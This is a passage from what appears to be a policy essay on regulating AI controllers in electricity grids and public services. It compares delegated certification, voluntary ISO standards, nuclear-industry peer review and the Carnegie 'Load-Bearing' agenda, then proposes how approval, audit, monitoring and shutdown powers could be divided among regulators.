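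Ending delegation altogether would require many more public engineers. Congress instead tightened it with a 2020 law that requires the FAA to approve the individuals who do delegated work and penalises companies that interfere with them. The EU's self-assessment of high-risk infrastructure systems will protect the public less in one respect, because no public authority has to approve the staff who carry it out.

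### Voluntary standards and peer review

Sharma and Pursiainen point out that voluntary standards are often more exact than laws, and cite two from the International Organization for Standardization. ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers AI in safety functions, including the use of non-AI protection around equipment that AI controls. ISO/IEC TS 8200 covers whether people can observe a system, take control of it and verify that they can do so. A committee of engineers can also revise a standard faster than a parliament can amend a statute. For the feeder, ISO/IEC TR 5469 supports relays with their own sensors, which a general duty to be "robust" might not.

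Sharma and Pursiainen treat standards as an addition to law. ARI (2026) objects to relying on standards alone. It and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, told the Senate in September that voluntary commitments bind companies only as much as the companies allow. The groups want government to set binding standards and require independent audits. Their letter concerns frontier AI, but voluntary standards for grid companies would have the same weakness, since a company could follow one until a deadline approached and then skip the tests.

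The American nuclear power industry is the best evidence that companies can discipline one another. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the owners of nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Teams that include experienced staff from other companies inspect each plant about every two years. They observe the work, compare it with the industry's best practice and give the plant a confidential grade, which INPO shares with other chief executives. An industry insurer also uses the grades when it sets premiums. Visiting engineers can spot an unsafe habit that a government inspector might miss, and managers may speak to them more openly because the report is private.

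The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, confidentially criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting enough improvement. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board, and the company's top executives left. The political scientist Joseph Rees argued in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that INPO's influence depended partly on the government regulator behind it.

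Nuclear companies also have unusually strong reasons to care about safety at each other's plants. An accident at one plant can turn the public against all of them, and under federal law every reactor's owner must help pay for a major accident at any other. Electricity companies have less at stake in another company's voltage controller. A regulator could give them more at stake by requiring all companies that use the same product to pay into a common fund for damaged appliances. If one company's careless testing then raised everyone's contributions, the others would have a reason to inspect that company.

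Small companies would need help to take part. Crichton and colleagues found large differences in resources within and between sectors, and recommended more mutual assistance, such as sharing staff and jointly vetting products. A workshop participant described responsibility for AI risk to them as a "hot potato" that executives throw to one another. A voluntary standard will have little effect in such a company until one named executive has to sign for the result.

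### The Carnegie agenda

*Load-Bearing*, a paper written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and published on 3 December, focuses on the services that use AI rather than the companies that supply it. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that American infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone is learning to protect it. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and note that utilities still struggle with the resulting cyber threats. The consequences of failure are worse this time. A faulty model at a bank may send a customer an unnecessary fraud alert, but a faulty control system can leave a town without water.

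Their agenda is to start applying established methods for introducing risky technology while companies are still choosing their systems. They argue that correcting mistakes later may be very difficult or too expensive. They also expect AI to replace staff gradually, leaving fewer people able to step in when it fails. On the feeder, writing a manual fallback into the first contract would cost far less than restoring one after the company had dismissed the engineers who knew how to use it.

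Pendleton and colleagues also warn that infrastructure and AI depend on each other. AI needs electricity, water and telecommunications, so the data centre that runs the feeder's language model may rely on the same grid that the model helps to control. After a blackout, the company might need the model to restore supply but be unable to restart it without power. In an earlier paper, from 2024, they discussed a similar concentration of risk in a few large cloud companies.

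The recommendations are for all branches of federal and state government, businesses, and non-governmental bodies. That breadth is realistic in the United States, where no single institution controls infrastructure. But it also lets each institution wait for another to act, so someone must turn the recommendations into specific duties. For local grids, the state commission could require a tested fallback before allowing the utility to recover the cost of a controller, and the utility could keep enough trained staff to use the fallback. Congress would have to regulate the makers of upstream models, because a state commission has little power over them.

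### Ways to divide approval, audit and monitoring

Existing systems and proposals divide the work quite differently, and each division leaves something uncovered.

| Arrangement | Approval | Audit | Monitoring | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU infrastructure, from December 2027 | Provider assesses itself | No routine outside audit | Provider and operator; authority can investigate | No outsider has to look before use |
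| Local US grid | Grid company; state commission may review spending | Commission may order one | Grid company | The commission may never examine the policy |
| Delegated certification | Public authority, relying partly on company staff | Public authority | Company and public authority | Pressure on staff; late changes |
| Separate model and sector regulators | Each approves its own part | Each audits its own part | Developer and operator | Nobody tests the parts together |
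| One sector regulator for everything | Regulator | Regulator | Operator, with public inspectors | The regulator must find fault with its own approval |

Giving all these powers to one regulator makes it clear who is responsible when something goes wrong. But a regulator that has approved a controller may be slow to admit later that it missed something. Having a separate body audit the controller reduces that problem but adds some delay and duplicated work, which is worthwhile when the controller can endanger people. The grid company's own approval and an occasional check should be enough for an advisory chatbot that summarises maintenance notes.

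For the feeder, a workable division would have the electricity regulator approve the complete system, including the conditions in which it may operate and the kinds of update that need fresh approval. An auditor chosen by the regulator would test the whole system and publish a summary. The grid company would monitor the controller daily and report illegal voltages, filter corrections and returns to conventional control to the regulator. A national AI authority would lend specialists, review products that many companies use and compare incidents across sectors. A regulator for AI models would require upstream suppliers to give notice of new versions and keep old ones available for testing.

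Under this division, the supplier would announce the September update before releasing it, and the grid company would test it with the existing policy. The lower ceilings would fall outside the approved range, so the company could not install the new model without the regulator's consent. The auditor would then see the loss of spare inverter capacity in simulation. Without the supplier's notice, the regulator and auditor might learn of the change only after the filter's corrections had been rising for weeks. A large grid company can secure that notice by contract, but a small one will probably need a law that requires it.

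The grid company must be able to switch the controller off at once, and the electricity regulator should be able to order this within hours on reasonable suspicion, without either waiting for the other bodies to agree. If the model regulator finds a dangerous fault, it should alert the sector regulators before forcing the supplier to withdraw the model, because a sudden withdrawal could disrupt every utility that uses it. The regulators could practise this once a year, with the utilities taking the model out of service on a spring morning when demand is low.

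A benefits agency needs a different arrangement because its minister both runs the service and has an interest in its reputation. It would be safer for an independent AI or data-protection authority to approve an AI caseworker, if that authority employs people who know benefits law. The state audit office could test samples of the caseworker's decisions, and an ombudsman or tribunal could report repeated errors to the authority. The authority would need the power to suspend the caseworker for all claimants.
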